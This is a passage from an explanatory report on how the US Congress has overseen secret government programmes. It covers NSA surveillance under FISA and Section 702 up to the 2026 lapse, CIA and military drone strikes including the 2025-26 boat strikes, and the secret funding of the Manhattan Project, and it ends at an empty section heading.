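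The Church Committee nearly missed both programmes. It gave the NSA investigation to two staff members, L. Britt Snider and Peter Fenn. Snider was 30, and recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that foreign intelligence was "quite literally, foreign" to him. The NSA had never had to answer to congressional overseers, and for months the two men found nothing. In May 1975, they noticed two brief references in papers about the CIA. One was to a New York office that the CIA had provided for the NSA to copy telegrams. The other was to a CIA request that the NSA monitor Americans in the antiwar movement. *Time of Investigations Part 1*, an NSA history, also traces the committee's interest in the agency to a chance find during a document search. The secretary of defense shut SHAMROCK down that May.

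The committee got another lead from James Bamford, a Navy reservist who had worked at a listening post in Puerto Rico and knew that eavesdropping on Americans had continued until at least the autumn of 1974. On 1 July 1975 he telephoned the committee to say that the NSA was lying, and the next morning he flew to Washington to testify, as he recounted in The Intercept (2014).

The NSA's director, Lew Allen, testified in public on 29 October and described the watch lists. Church opened the hearing by saying that the agency's name was "unknown to most Americans", according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975). The Ford administration wanted SHAMROCK kept secret, but on 6 November the committee debated the matter and Church read the committee's findings aloud. When a House subcommittee under Bella Abzug called the cable companies to testify, President Ford claimed executive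 privilege on their behalf, but some of their executives testified anyway.

### The 1978 Act and its court

*The Ford Administration, the National Security Agency, and the "Year of Intelligence"* (Roady, 2020) argues that the administration kept these disclosures from leading Congress to write detailed rules for everything the NSA did. The administration controlled what information reached the Church Committee, and it took the lead in drafting a new legal framework before Congress or the courts could impose one. In March 1976 Ford sent Congress a bill, prepared under Attorney General Edward Levi, that would require warrants for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States but leave the NSA's collection abroad to the president.

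The legislative record fits Roady's account well. A far more ambitious Senate bill of 1978 would have given each intelligence agency a detailed charter of what it could and could not do, but it died in 1980. The narrower bill became the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the Senate passed 95 to 1 and President Carter signed in October 1978. The administration also had reasons beyond outmanoeuvring Congress to support FISA. Judges had started to question warrantless wiretaps, and the officials who ordered them and the companies that helped wanted protection from lawsuits.

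Under FISA, an official who wants to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence must first get the attorney general's approval and then apply to a judge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the target, explain under oath why the official believes that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and propose procedures to limit what the government keeps about Americans. The judge must find probable cause for that belief, whereas an ordinary criminal wiretap requires probable cause that someone is committing a crime. The president can authorize wiretaps without a court order on lines that only foreign powers use, if there is no substantial likelihood of picking up Americans' communications. Officials who wiretap outside the law's terms commit a crime.

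The applications go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The chief justice chooses its members from sitting federal judges. The court originally had seven judges and has had eleven since 2001. They take turns hearing cases in a secure courtroom in Washington, where usually only the government's lawyers appear. The target never learns of the application and so cannot contest it, but the government can appeal a refusal to a three-judge Court of Review.

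Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it turned down only about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure leaves out applications that the government withdrew or rewrote after the court's staff raised objections. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that the court had required substantive changes to about a quarter of applications over a three-month period. Outsiders can't tell from either number whether the judges asked the right questions. The attorney general must report on FISA surveillance to the intelligence committees twice a year, so Congress can check whether the system is running, though it has no say in particular cases.

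FISA left out most of what the NSA does. It did not cover interception abroad, even of Americans living there. It also did not cover most international calls carried by satellite, as many then were, unless the NSA was deliberately targeting a particular American inside the country. Presidents regulated this collection by executive order, and since 1981 the main one has been Reagan's Executive Order 12333. As international traffic moved from satellites to undersea cables, and foreigners began to use American email services, the 1978 rules came to cover more of the NSA's foreign targets. This gave officials a reason to seek changes to the law and, for a time, a reason to bypass it.

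### Surveillance without the court

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the FISA court. The agency could intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a warrant if it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also gathered records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk, which showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Bush renewed the authorisation roughly every 45 days.

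The White House first briefed Congress on 25 October 2001, and told only the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. Over the next four years it briefed a few others, mainly party leaders. Vice-President Dick Cheney hosted many of the briefings. Those briefed could not consult their staff or a lawyer, or tell the rest of their committees.

Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Cheney by hand in July 2003 that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. He had no technical or legal training and nobody he could ask. He put a sealed copy in the committee's safe as proof that he had objected, but the letter had no other effect. He could not cut off the programme's funds without the votes of colleagues who did not know it existed.

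In March 2004 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that part of the programme was illegal and refused to certify it. The White House urgently briefed congressional leaders, including those of the intelligence committees. Alberto Gonzales, then the president's counsel, later said the legislators had agreed that the programme should continue, but several Democrats who were there denied this. Bush changed the programme only after senior Justice Department officials, including the director of the FBI, threatened to resign.

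The law probably did not allow such limited briefings. The Gang of Eight procedure applies to covert action, but this programme was intelligence gathering, which agencies must report to the full committees. For that reason, the Congressional Research Service concluded in a January 2006 memorandum that the briefings appeared inconsistent with the law. By then the programme was public, because James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had reported it in the *New York Times* on 16 December 2005. The paper had held the story for about a year at the White House's request. On the day it appeared, senators blocked a vote on renewing expiring parts of the Patriot Act, and some said they had decided because of the report.

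The surveillance continued after it was exposed. In January 2007 the administration persuaded a FISA judge to approve it, but a second judge took a stricter view, and officials asked Congress for a new law. In August, just before its summer recess, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government target people abroad without individual court orders. The Act was to expire after six months, and legislators argued for much of that time about whether to protect the phone companies that had helped the NSA since 2001 and now faced some 40 lawsuits. They had not agreed when the Act lapsed in February 2008. In July Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which gave the companies retroactive immunity and made most of the new powers available for four and a half years.

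The 2008 Act no longer required individual court orders for surveillance of foreigners abroad, even when the NSA collects their messages inside the United States. It was stricter than the 1978 law in one respect, extending the court's protection to Americans overseas.

| Target | Rule before 2007 | Rule under the 2008 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the United States | Individual court order | Individual court order |
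| American abroad | Attorney general's approval | Individual court order |
| Foreigner abroad, collected inside the United States | Often an individual court order | Yearly court approval of general procedures |
| Foreigner abroad, collected abroad | Executive order, no court | Executive order, no court |

### Snowden and the phone records

The bulk collection of phone records also continued. In May 2006 the FISA court approved it under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The judges accepted that the records of nearly every call in the country could be relevant, because investigators might need to search them later. The intelligence and judiciary committees had access to this secret interpretation, but most other members were unaware of it when Congress renewed section 215 in 2011.

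Members of Congress who did know about the NSA's data collection could not discuss it publicly. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was false, but the secrecy rules kept him from correcting it in public.

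Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. The first story, on 5 June 2013, revealed a court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Bush's programme had initially bypassed the FISA court, but the call-records programme had a judge's approval and the support of the committees' leaders. The institutions Congress had built in the 1970s had reviewed it and let it continue, while the public had no way of knowing what the law now meant.

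Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, and John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, tried to end the collection by denying it money in the annual defence spending bill. The White House, the NSA and the leaders of both parties lobbied against them. On 24 July the House held a vote that had not been possible two months earlier. It defeated the amendment by 205 votes to 217, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour. The amendment would have passed if seven opponents had switched sides.

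In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported that it had found no case in which the programme's phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The section was due to expire at the end of that month. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, wanted to renew it unchanged but could not find the votes, and the section lapsed. On 2 June the Senate gave way and passed the USA FREEDOM Act.

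Under the new law the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to search for a particular number and its contacts. Judges could appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government on new legal questions. The government also had to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it could, so that an interpretation like the one from 2006 would not stay secret. The NSA later found that it had received records it had no right to, deleted three years' worth in 2018 and stopped using the new phone programme. Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it.

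### What Section 702 allows

The more valuable power is Section 702, the part of the 2008 Act that covers foreigners abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court a certification setting out how the agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep about Americans, and search what they have collected. The court reviews these procedures without seeing a list of targets, and may approve them for up to a year. The government then directs phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications. It collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on them, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

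The NSA is not allowed to target Americans this way, but it keeps their side of a conversation with anyone it targets. If an American engineer writes to a foreign official the NSA is watching, her email goes into the database. An FBI agent may later be able to find it by searching for her name, without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search. The government replies that it has already collected the message lawfully, and that waiting for a warrant would slow urgent cases, including ones where the American is the victim of a foreign plot or hack.

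The FBI's record has damaged that argument. Court opinions released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people at racial justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. When Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2024, a House amendment to require warrants failed in a 212–212 tie. To win over reluctant Republicans, House leaders cut the renewal from five years to two.

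Congress made 56 changes to the programme in that renewal, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). Agents had to record their reasons for searching for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department had to audit the searches. In August 2024, four months after the law passed, Justice Department officials learned that the FBI was using a filtering tool to search the data without counting or tracking those searches. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University that campaigns for tighter limits, says that a March 2025 court opinion revealed systemic violations of the new rules. Supporters had cited a steep fall in recorded searches as proof that the rules worked, but that fall is much weaker evidence if the FBI could search without leaving a record.

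### The 2026 lapse

The two years ran out on 20 April 2026. Congress extended Section 702 to 30 April and then to 12 June. The House passed a three-year renewal in late April, but it stalled in the Senate. Privacy-minded members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement. Others agreed with the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026), which argued that the critics were reviving changes Congress had rejected two years before, and that these changes would weaken the programme.

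Members were again debating a power without knowing how the FISA court had interpreted it. On 17 March the court had approved another year of collection, in an opinion that also criticised how agencies searched for Americans' messages. Wyden wanted the April extension to require the opinion's release, but he settled for a letter in which the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish it within 15 days. The administration refused. Wyden (2026) then told his colleagues that the opinion described "serious abuses", and that they could read his classified account of it in the Senate's secure office. Senators who read the account could not tell their constituents what the judges had objected to.

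President Trump then lost the support of most of the Democrats who might have voted to renew Section 702 by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats said they would not entrust its surveillance powers to him. On 5 June seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a renewal bill (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June House leaders tried to pass a short extension under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, but it failed by 198 votes to 218, with only seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). Section 702 expired the next day, for the first time since Congress enacted it in 2008.

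Collection continued because the 2008 Act allows orders and directives already in force to run until they expire, and the court's approval of 17 March lasts a year. Companies must still comply, and the Brennan Center notes that they risk fines of $250,000 a day or more if they do not. Some members of Congress expect a legal challenge, but the nearest precedent favours the government. After the Protect America Act lapsed in 2008, the FISA court held that directives issued under that Act remained binding and that the court could still enforce them. However, the court was interpreting that Act's wording, and the Court of Review upheld the result without discussing whether the lower court had kept its jurisdiction.

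A month later, Congress no longer treated renewal as urgent. Speaker Mike Johnson had earlier warned that the president's daily briefing depended heavily on the power, but the House was now waiting for the Senate to act. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) attributed this partly to the fact that collection had continued. One Republican described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark." Trump had meanwhile said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill. Democrats had said they might support renewal under a permanent director of national intelligence. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton to the post on 28 July on a party-line vote, but no renewal followed.

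The March opinion also stayed secret. The administration had 180 days under its published policy to review the opinion for release, and that period ended on 13 September. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded the names of the officials responsible, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which cites a report in *WIRED*. The judges had reportedly objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. Justice Department officials had found much the same fault at the FBI in 2024. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, sued to obtain the opinion on 24 November.

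By then Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and the argument had shifted to timing. Supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it before the new Congress met in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching it to the annual defence authorisation act. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act quickly, and said that if Congress waited, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). A coalition of 27 groups urged leaders to keep it out of the defence bill because they also expected waiting to change the law. Section 702 was still lapsed in late November.

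Himes's remark is good evidence that the sunset had shifted bargaining power to the programme's critics. He supported the programme and expected to get worse terms by waiting, so the critics had gained something by refusing to renew it in June. The clause that kept collection going probably helped them, because members who voted no could answer the charge that they were blinding the intelligence agencies overnight. But because of the same clause, the administration lost nothing it needed in June and felt no pressure to release the court's opinion or accept a warrant rule. The June votes are also hard to treat as a judgement on surveillance, since many Democrats were voting against Pulte.

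The phone records programme permanently lost its legal basis in 2020 because the NSA had already given it up and few people in government would defend it. Section 702 has much stronger defenders. According to the Congressional Research Service, two of them, Cotton and Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley, urged the administration on 6 June to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. An order could expand collection abroad, where no court reviews the NSA's choice of foreign targets. It could not easily replace what American companies now hand over, because FISA still governs surveillance inside the United States.

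The lapse also removed safeguards, including the requirement for a court order to target an American overseas, which was in the same part of the law as Section 702. If Congress does not act by 17 March 2027, the programme's remaining authority will run out, and the government will generally need a separate court order for each foreigner whose messages it wants to collect inside the United States.

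## How did Congress come to oversee armed drones?

When the CIA first used a drone to kill people outside a war zone, in November 2002, the two intelligence committees were about 25 years old, and the rules and staff for overseeing covert action were in place. The intelligence committees still took about seven years to start examining the strikes closely, and the committees that oversee the military took longer.

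### From Yemen to Pakistan

On 3 November 2002 a CIA Predator drone fired a missile at a car in the Yemeni desert, killing six men. They included Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom US officials suspected of planning the 2000 bombing of the USS *Cole*, and Kamal Derwish, an American citizen. The United States had already been using armed drones in Afghanistan for a year. According to press reports, the CIA was acting under a broad finding that President Bush had signed six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

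Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz praised the strike on television two days later, so Congress did not need a leak to learn that armed drones existed. But the programme remained officially covert, and no president publicly acknowledged the drone strikes in Pakistan until Barack Obama did in January 2012.

Those strikes began in June 2004 in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, counted 51 under Bush and 128 in 2010, the peak year under Obama. By 2018 it had counted 430 strikes that killed between 2,515 and 4,026 people, including 424 to 969 civilians. New America, a Washington think tank, counted 414 strikes and 245 to 303 civilian deaths. In mid-2012, before it revised its data, its upper estimate of civilian deaths was 471.

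The estimates differ because few outsiders could reach the area, and local reporters relied heavily on villagers and unnamed Pakistani officials. The CIA did not always know whom it had killed either, because in "signature strikes" it fired at unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern it associated with militants. Peter Bergen, who supervised New America's tally, called it "the least unreliable thing out there", given how little the government disclosed.

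### Watching the videos

In the early years, the intelligence committees did little more than learn that a strike had happened. A former senior CIA official who left in 2009 said that no congressional staff came to watch videos of the strikes in his time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012). That changed after Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, became chair of the Senate committee in 2009 and asked for regular reviews. By May 2012 her staff had held 28 monthly meetings, so the reviews probably began around the start of 2010.

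Once a month, aides from both intelligence committees went to CIA headquarters to watch recordings of the latest strikes. They read the intelligence the agency had used to justify each strike, and sometimes saw intercepted phone calls and the CIA's assessment of who had died. Few people outside the CIA and the president's circle saw as much. The committees also received notice shortly after each strike.

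The aides had no independent evidence to compare with the CIA's, and nobody from the committees could interview witnesses in the tribal areas. One senior aide told the Los Angeles Times that he was not an imagery analyst and could judge only whether the agency's description roughly matched what his "untrained eyes" saw. Some colleagues had years of experience in military intelligence, but two advisers to the committee's senior Republican had spent most of their careers on the agriculture committee.

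A drone strike on 4 June 2012 killed Abu Yahya al-Libi, al-Qaeda's second-in-command. News organisations quoted local officials who said 15 suspected militants had died. Congressional aides said video of the strike showed only al-Libi being killed, and cited this as proof that press counts were unreliable. Amnesty International later interviewed residents who described several missiles, including one that hit people who had come to help the wounded. If the residents were right, the video could have been accurate and still have left out most of the deaths.

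The way officials counted casualties caused a similar problem. In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the administration treated all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. At a hearing in February 2013, Feinstein said civilian deaths were typically in the single digits each year. A commentary in Common Dreams (2013) complained that she was taking the CIA's word and seemed unaware of the newspaper's report. A video can show that a man died without showing whether he was a militant, so watching more footage would not have settled the matter.

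Committee officials said that the reviews had made the CIA more careful, but they could name almost nothing the agency had changed. One senior aide doubted that the staff had ever seen a strike they considered inappropriate. Adam Schiff, a Democrat on the House committee who had watched some of the videos, praised the CIA's care but was not convinced that everyone killed in signature strikes was a militant. In June 2012, 26 members of Congress, nearly all of them Democrats, wrote to Obama that the drone campaigns had "virtually no transparency, accountability or oversight". One of them, Hank Johnson, sat on the House Armed Services Committee, which oversaw the military's strikes.

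### The military's own strikes

The military's Joint Special Operations Command was also flying armed drones over Yemen and Somalia. The armed services committees had much less information about these strikes than the intelligence committees had about the CIA's. From early 2012 the law entitled them to quarterly briefings on counterterrorism operations, but no statute required notice of each strike until the end of 2013. There is also no public record of their staff reviewing strike videos every month.

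Because Title 10 governs the military and Title 50 governs intelligence, similar drone strikes could fall under different congressional committees. On 30 September 2011 a CIA drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric whom the government accused of directing al-Qaeda attacks. Two weeks later another drone killed his 16-year-old son Abdulrahman, also an American citizen. Journalists reported that this was a military strike aimed at someone else. Hathaway and colleagues argue that drones combined intelligence work with military force and so blurred a boundary on which Congress had built its committee system.

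### What changed in 2013

Killing an American citizen raised a legal question that no one could settle by watching videos. Since 2010 Feinstein's committee had been asking for all of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions on targeted killing. The office is the part of the Justice Department that tells agencies what the law allows. In June 2012 the administration instead gave the intelligence and judiciary committees a white paper summarising its reasoning. NBC News published the white paper on 4 February 2013, and Feinstein said her committee still wanted the opinions themselves, as reported in Roll Call's *After Leaked Memo on Drone Killings, Senators Still Seek More Details* (2013).

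The white paper argued that the government could lawfully kill a US citizen abroad who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda if three conditions held. An informed, high-level official had to decide that the person posed an imminent threat, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the laws of war. The paper defined "imminent" so broadly that officials needed no clear evidence of a particular attack in the near future. Committee members had been unable to discuss that definition publicly for eight months, but now anyone could dispute it.

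The leak came three days before the confirmation hearing of John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser and his choice to run the CIA. Senators threatened to delay the nomination, and the White House gave the intelligence committees two of the opinions, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). Feinstein had asked for nine. At the hearing, according to Airwars, Senator Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat who had served on the committee for more than ten years, said she felt "jerked around" by every CIA director except Leon Panetta. The White House released more opinions before the committee voted on Brennan in early March.

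On 6 March Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who was not on the intelligence committee, held the Senate floor for nearly 13 hours to delay the final vote. He wanted to know whether the president could use a drone to kill an American on US soil who was not engaged in combat. The attorney general, Eric Holder, replied the next day that the president could not, and the Senate confirmed Brennan by 63 votes to 34. Paul could ask about the limits of this power without special access to secrets because the government had by then partly explained it in public.

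Nominations proved useful again in 2014, when Obama chose David Barron, who had written the main opinion on Awlaki, to be an appeals court judge. Paul and other senators demanded the opinion. Separately, a federal appeals court ordered the government to release a redacted version, partly because officials had discussed the legal analysis too openly to keep it secret. That version became public in June.

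Congress also gave its defence committees the right to be notified of individual strikes. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, proposed the rule in May 2013, and it became law that December as section 130f of Title 10. The first version exempted Afghanistan, where most US drone strikes took place, and lacked the 48-hour deadline for notice, which Congress added later.

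Obama meanwhile wanted the military to take over more of the CIA's strikes, which could have made them easier to discuss publicly. In January 2014 the *Washington Post* reported that the appropriations committees had blocked the transfer by restricting funds for it in the classified annex to a spending bill. The public could not read the provision, and most members of Congress had little chance to debate it. Feinstein had argued that the CIA showed more patience than the military and did the job better. She had three years of reviews of the CIA, but nothing comparable for the military. The transfer would also have moved the strikes out of her committee's jurisdiction, so its preference for the CIA is weak evidence that the agency was more careful.

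### Counting civilian deaths

The Senate intelligence committee approved a bill in November 2013 that would have required the president to publish a yearly count of the people killed in drone strikes. Senators removed the requirement the following April, after the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, objected. The first official count therefore came from President Obama, who signed an executive order on 1 July 2016 requiring a yearly public report on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, with the numbers of combatants and civilians killed. The order covered the CIA and the military.

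According to the first report, 473 strikes between January 2009 and December 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. The report acknowledged that outside groups' estimates of civilian deaths ranged from just over 200 to about 900. The official total averages roughly nine to seventeen civilian deaths a year, not far from the figure Feinstein gave in 2013, but both figures came from the agencies that carried out the strikes. The report didn't list individual strikes or their dates and places, so nobody could check them against witness accounts or press reports.

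A defence authorisation act that Congress passed in November 2017 and Trump signed in December required the Pentagon to report every year on civilian casualties from its operations. The act covered conventional war zones, which Obama's order did not, but it left out the CIA. The Trump administration missed the May 2018 deadline for the report that Obama's order required, and in March 2019 Trump revoked that requirement. The Pentagon still had to publish its figures, because a president cannot cancel a statute by executive order, but the public count no longer included the CIA's strikes.

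A strike on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, again showed the limits of official counting. The operators of a military drone in Kabul fired at a car they believed was carrying explosives for an attack on the airport. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been carrying water containers. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The *New York Times* published its reconstruction of the strike on 10 September, and a week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake.

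Prompt notice to Congress could not have exposed this error, since the military at first believed it had stopped an attack. Reporters found the truth because they could get to Kabul, and Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues could explain where he had driven that day. Few journalists could do the same in Pakistan's tribal areas. The Air Force's inspector general later found mistakes but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined no one.

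### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs from Venezuela. The attack killed 11 people, including two who survived the first strike and died in a second. The campaign later spread to the eastern Pacific. Unlike the CIA strikes in Pakistan, it was public from the start, and officials posted videos online. Presidents had cited Congress's authorisation of force against those responsible for 11 September to justify earlier drone campaigns, but Congress had passed nothing similar against drug cartels.

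Many of these attacks used drones, but no complete public list exists. In November 2025 an administration official told reporters that drones had carried out most of the strikes. Federal judge Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026) later described the campaign as "lethal drone strikes". Crewed gunships have also taken part, according to press reports. The *New York Times* reported that an aircraft painted to look like a civilian plane carried out the 2 September attack.

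Drones also affected the argument over Congress's powers. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. The administration argued that the strikes were not hostilities because drones could fire from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. Hathaway and colleagues warned in 2021 that the law suited drones badly, since some people take troops on the ground as its main trigger. Congress could have settled the matter by voting to stop the campaign, but the Senate rejected a measure to do so by 51 votes to 48 in October 2025.

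The armed services committees began by asking for documents. On 23 September the leaders of the Senate committee, Republican Roger Wicker and Democrat Jack Reed, sent a letter requesting the execute orders, which direct the military to begin an operation. The law already required the Pentagon to send such orders to Congress, within 15 days according to the Oman Observer's *Top senators slam Pentagon boat strikes*. On 6 October the two senators sent a second letter requesting the Justice Department's legal opinion and a list of the groups the military could target. They had received none of these documents by 31 October, so they made both letters public, according to Roll Call's *SASC leaders press DOD for legal justification of boat strikes* (2025).

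Two days earlier, the administration had shown the legal opinion to a group of Republican senators and left out the Democrats. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the Republicans should have walked out (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2025). The House Armed Services Committee had a bipartisan briefing the next day, but Pentagon lawyers withdrew at the last minute. Most of the members' questions were about the law, and the remaining officials said they could not answer those without lawyers (Axios, *Dems rage at "unsatisfactory" Trump briefing on drug boat strikes*, 2025).

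The administration made the opinion available to more lawmakers in November. 1News (2025) reported that the Justice Department had signed it on 5 September, three days after the first attack. According to The Intercept (2025), the opinion concluded that the strikes were lawful and that the personnel involved were immune from prosecution, and it came with a list of cartels and criminal groups.

Members of the armed services committees learned from the press that two people had survived the first strike on 2 September. The *Washington Post* reported in late November that the military had then killed them, and both committees promised bipartisan inquiries. Senator Jack Reed later said that the Pentagon had left the survivors out of several briefings over a period of months, and his statement mentions dozens of unanswered questions about the Pentagon's initial notifications (Reed's office, *Reed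 Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump's Boat Strike Campaign*). Congress was therefore receiving notices, but they contained too little information for members to understand what had happened.

On 4 December 2025 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, showed the video to the leaders of the armed services and intelligence committees. Lawmakers said afterwards that the officers had denied receiving an order from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to kill everyone aboard (CBS News' *Lawmakers see video of second strike on boat survivors*). The officers did not bring the written orders or any recording of spoken commands, according to Little Apple Post (2025). Hegseth later let other members of the armed services committees watch the video but refused to release it to the public. A bill from Schiff, by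 then a senator, would have required that it be shown to every member of Congress and then to the public.

The same footage widened the disagreement between the parties. Some Republicans said it justified the second strike, while Democrats called it deeply disturbing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that one defender accused Democrats of having kept silent while US forces carried out "identical strikes" for years. The intelligence committees had indeed offered little resistance to earlier drone campaigns, and Amnesty had described a second missile hitting rescuers in Pakistan. But the government claimed authority for those campaigns under a law that Congress had passed, which it did not do for the boat strikes.

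Congress also used its control of money, withholding part of Hegseth's travel budget until he supplied unedited video of the strikes and copies of the execute orders. This condition was in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Wicker said on 18 December that the briefings had convinced him the strikes rested on "sound legal advice" (Senator Roger Wicker's office, *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement Following Briefing on Lethal Kinetic Strikes*, 2025). Reed was still dissatisfied and wanted the orders, all the videos, and the communications between commanders and aircraft on 2 September.

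In June 2026 the Senate committee again restricted travel money in its next defence bill, tying it to unedited video of the strikes, and asked how the Pentagon decides when to notify Congress of sensitive military operations (Military Times, 2026). The earlier penalty had evidently been too small to get the committee what it wanted. The committee also used the bill to demand the unredacted investigation of a February strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 150 people, most of them children (The Washington Times, 2026). In September Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress had yet to see any evidence that the boats warranted lethal force (House Armed Services Committee Democrats).

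The public still could not read the legal opinion in late November 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups had sued for it, and on 30 September Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected several of the government's reasons for withholding it. He found that the Pentagon was using the opinion as its "working law", which an agency cannot keep secret merely by calling it legal advice. The opinion might still be protected as advice to the president, so he ordered the government to tell him privately who had read it. The government asked him to withdraw that order, and on 27 October he refused, calling its arguments "baseless". *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that the parties were still arguing over the president's privilege on 21 November.

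The strikes continued, and an attack that killed six people on 30 November was the 73rd the military had disclosed. Officials did not name the dead or give their nationalities (Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026)). By early December the campaign had killed at least 248 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). Democrats could demand the missing records, but Republican chairs controlled the committees' subpoenas. Democrats will gain that control when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

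## When did oversight arrive early or without a scandal?

Congress has sometimes acted without waiting for a scandal. It created a powerful committee on atomic energy within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, and it wrote reporting rules for secret weapons programmes before the B-2 stealth bomber first flew. In the 2010s it required notice of military cyber operations, although nobody had exposed an abuse. Oversight of the bomb and the bomber was only partly early, because officials had already spent years and large sums on both while informing only a handful of legislators.

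### Paying for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, at first ran on money that Congress had voted for other purposes, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead, and they wanted more money than they could divert. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, secretly met House and Senate leaders and asked them for funds and for help in heading off questions. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell his staff where he was going. Senator Elmer Thomas later wrote that he had never heard of fission before the meeting.

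Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who traced the funding, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. She found no debate about it in either chamber's record.

Other members knew that something large was under way. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in a memo that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House appropriations subcommittee in secret sessions, and that members had heard a good deal about it from constituents. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who inspected military sites at his own expense, repeatedly asked to see the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but officials refused until 1945. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, also asked about the spending.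 Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

The cost and size of the atomic bomb project made members of Congress curious, but in wartime a few leaders could contain their questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes the project as a template for later secret programmes, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

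### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

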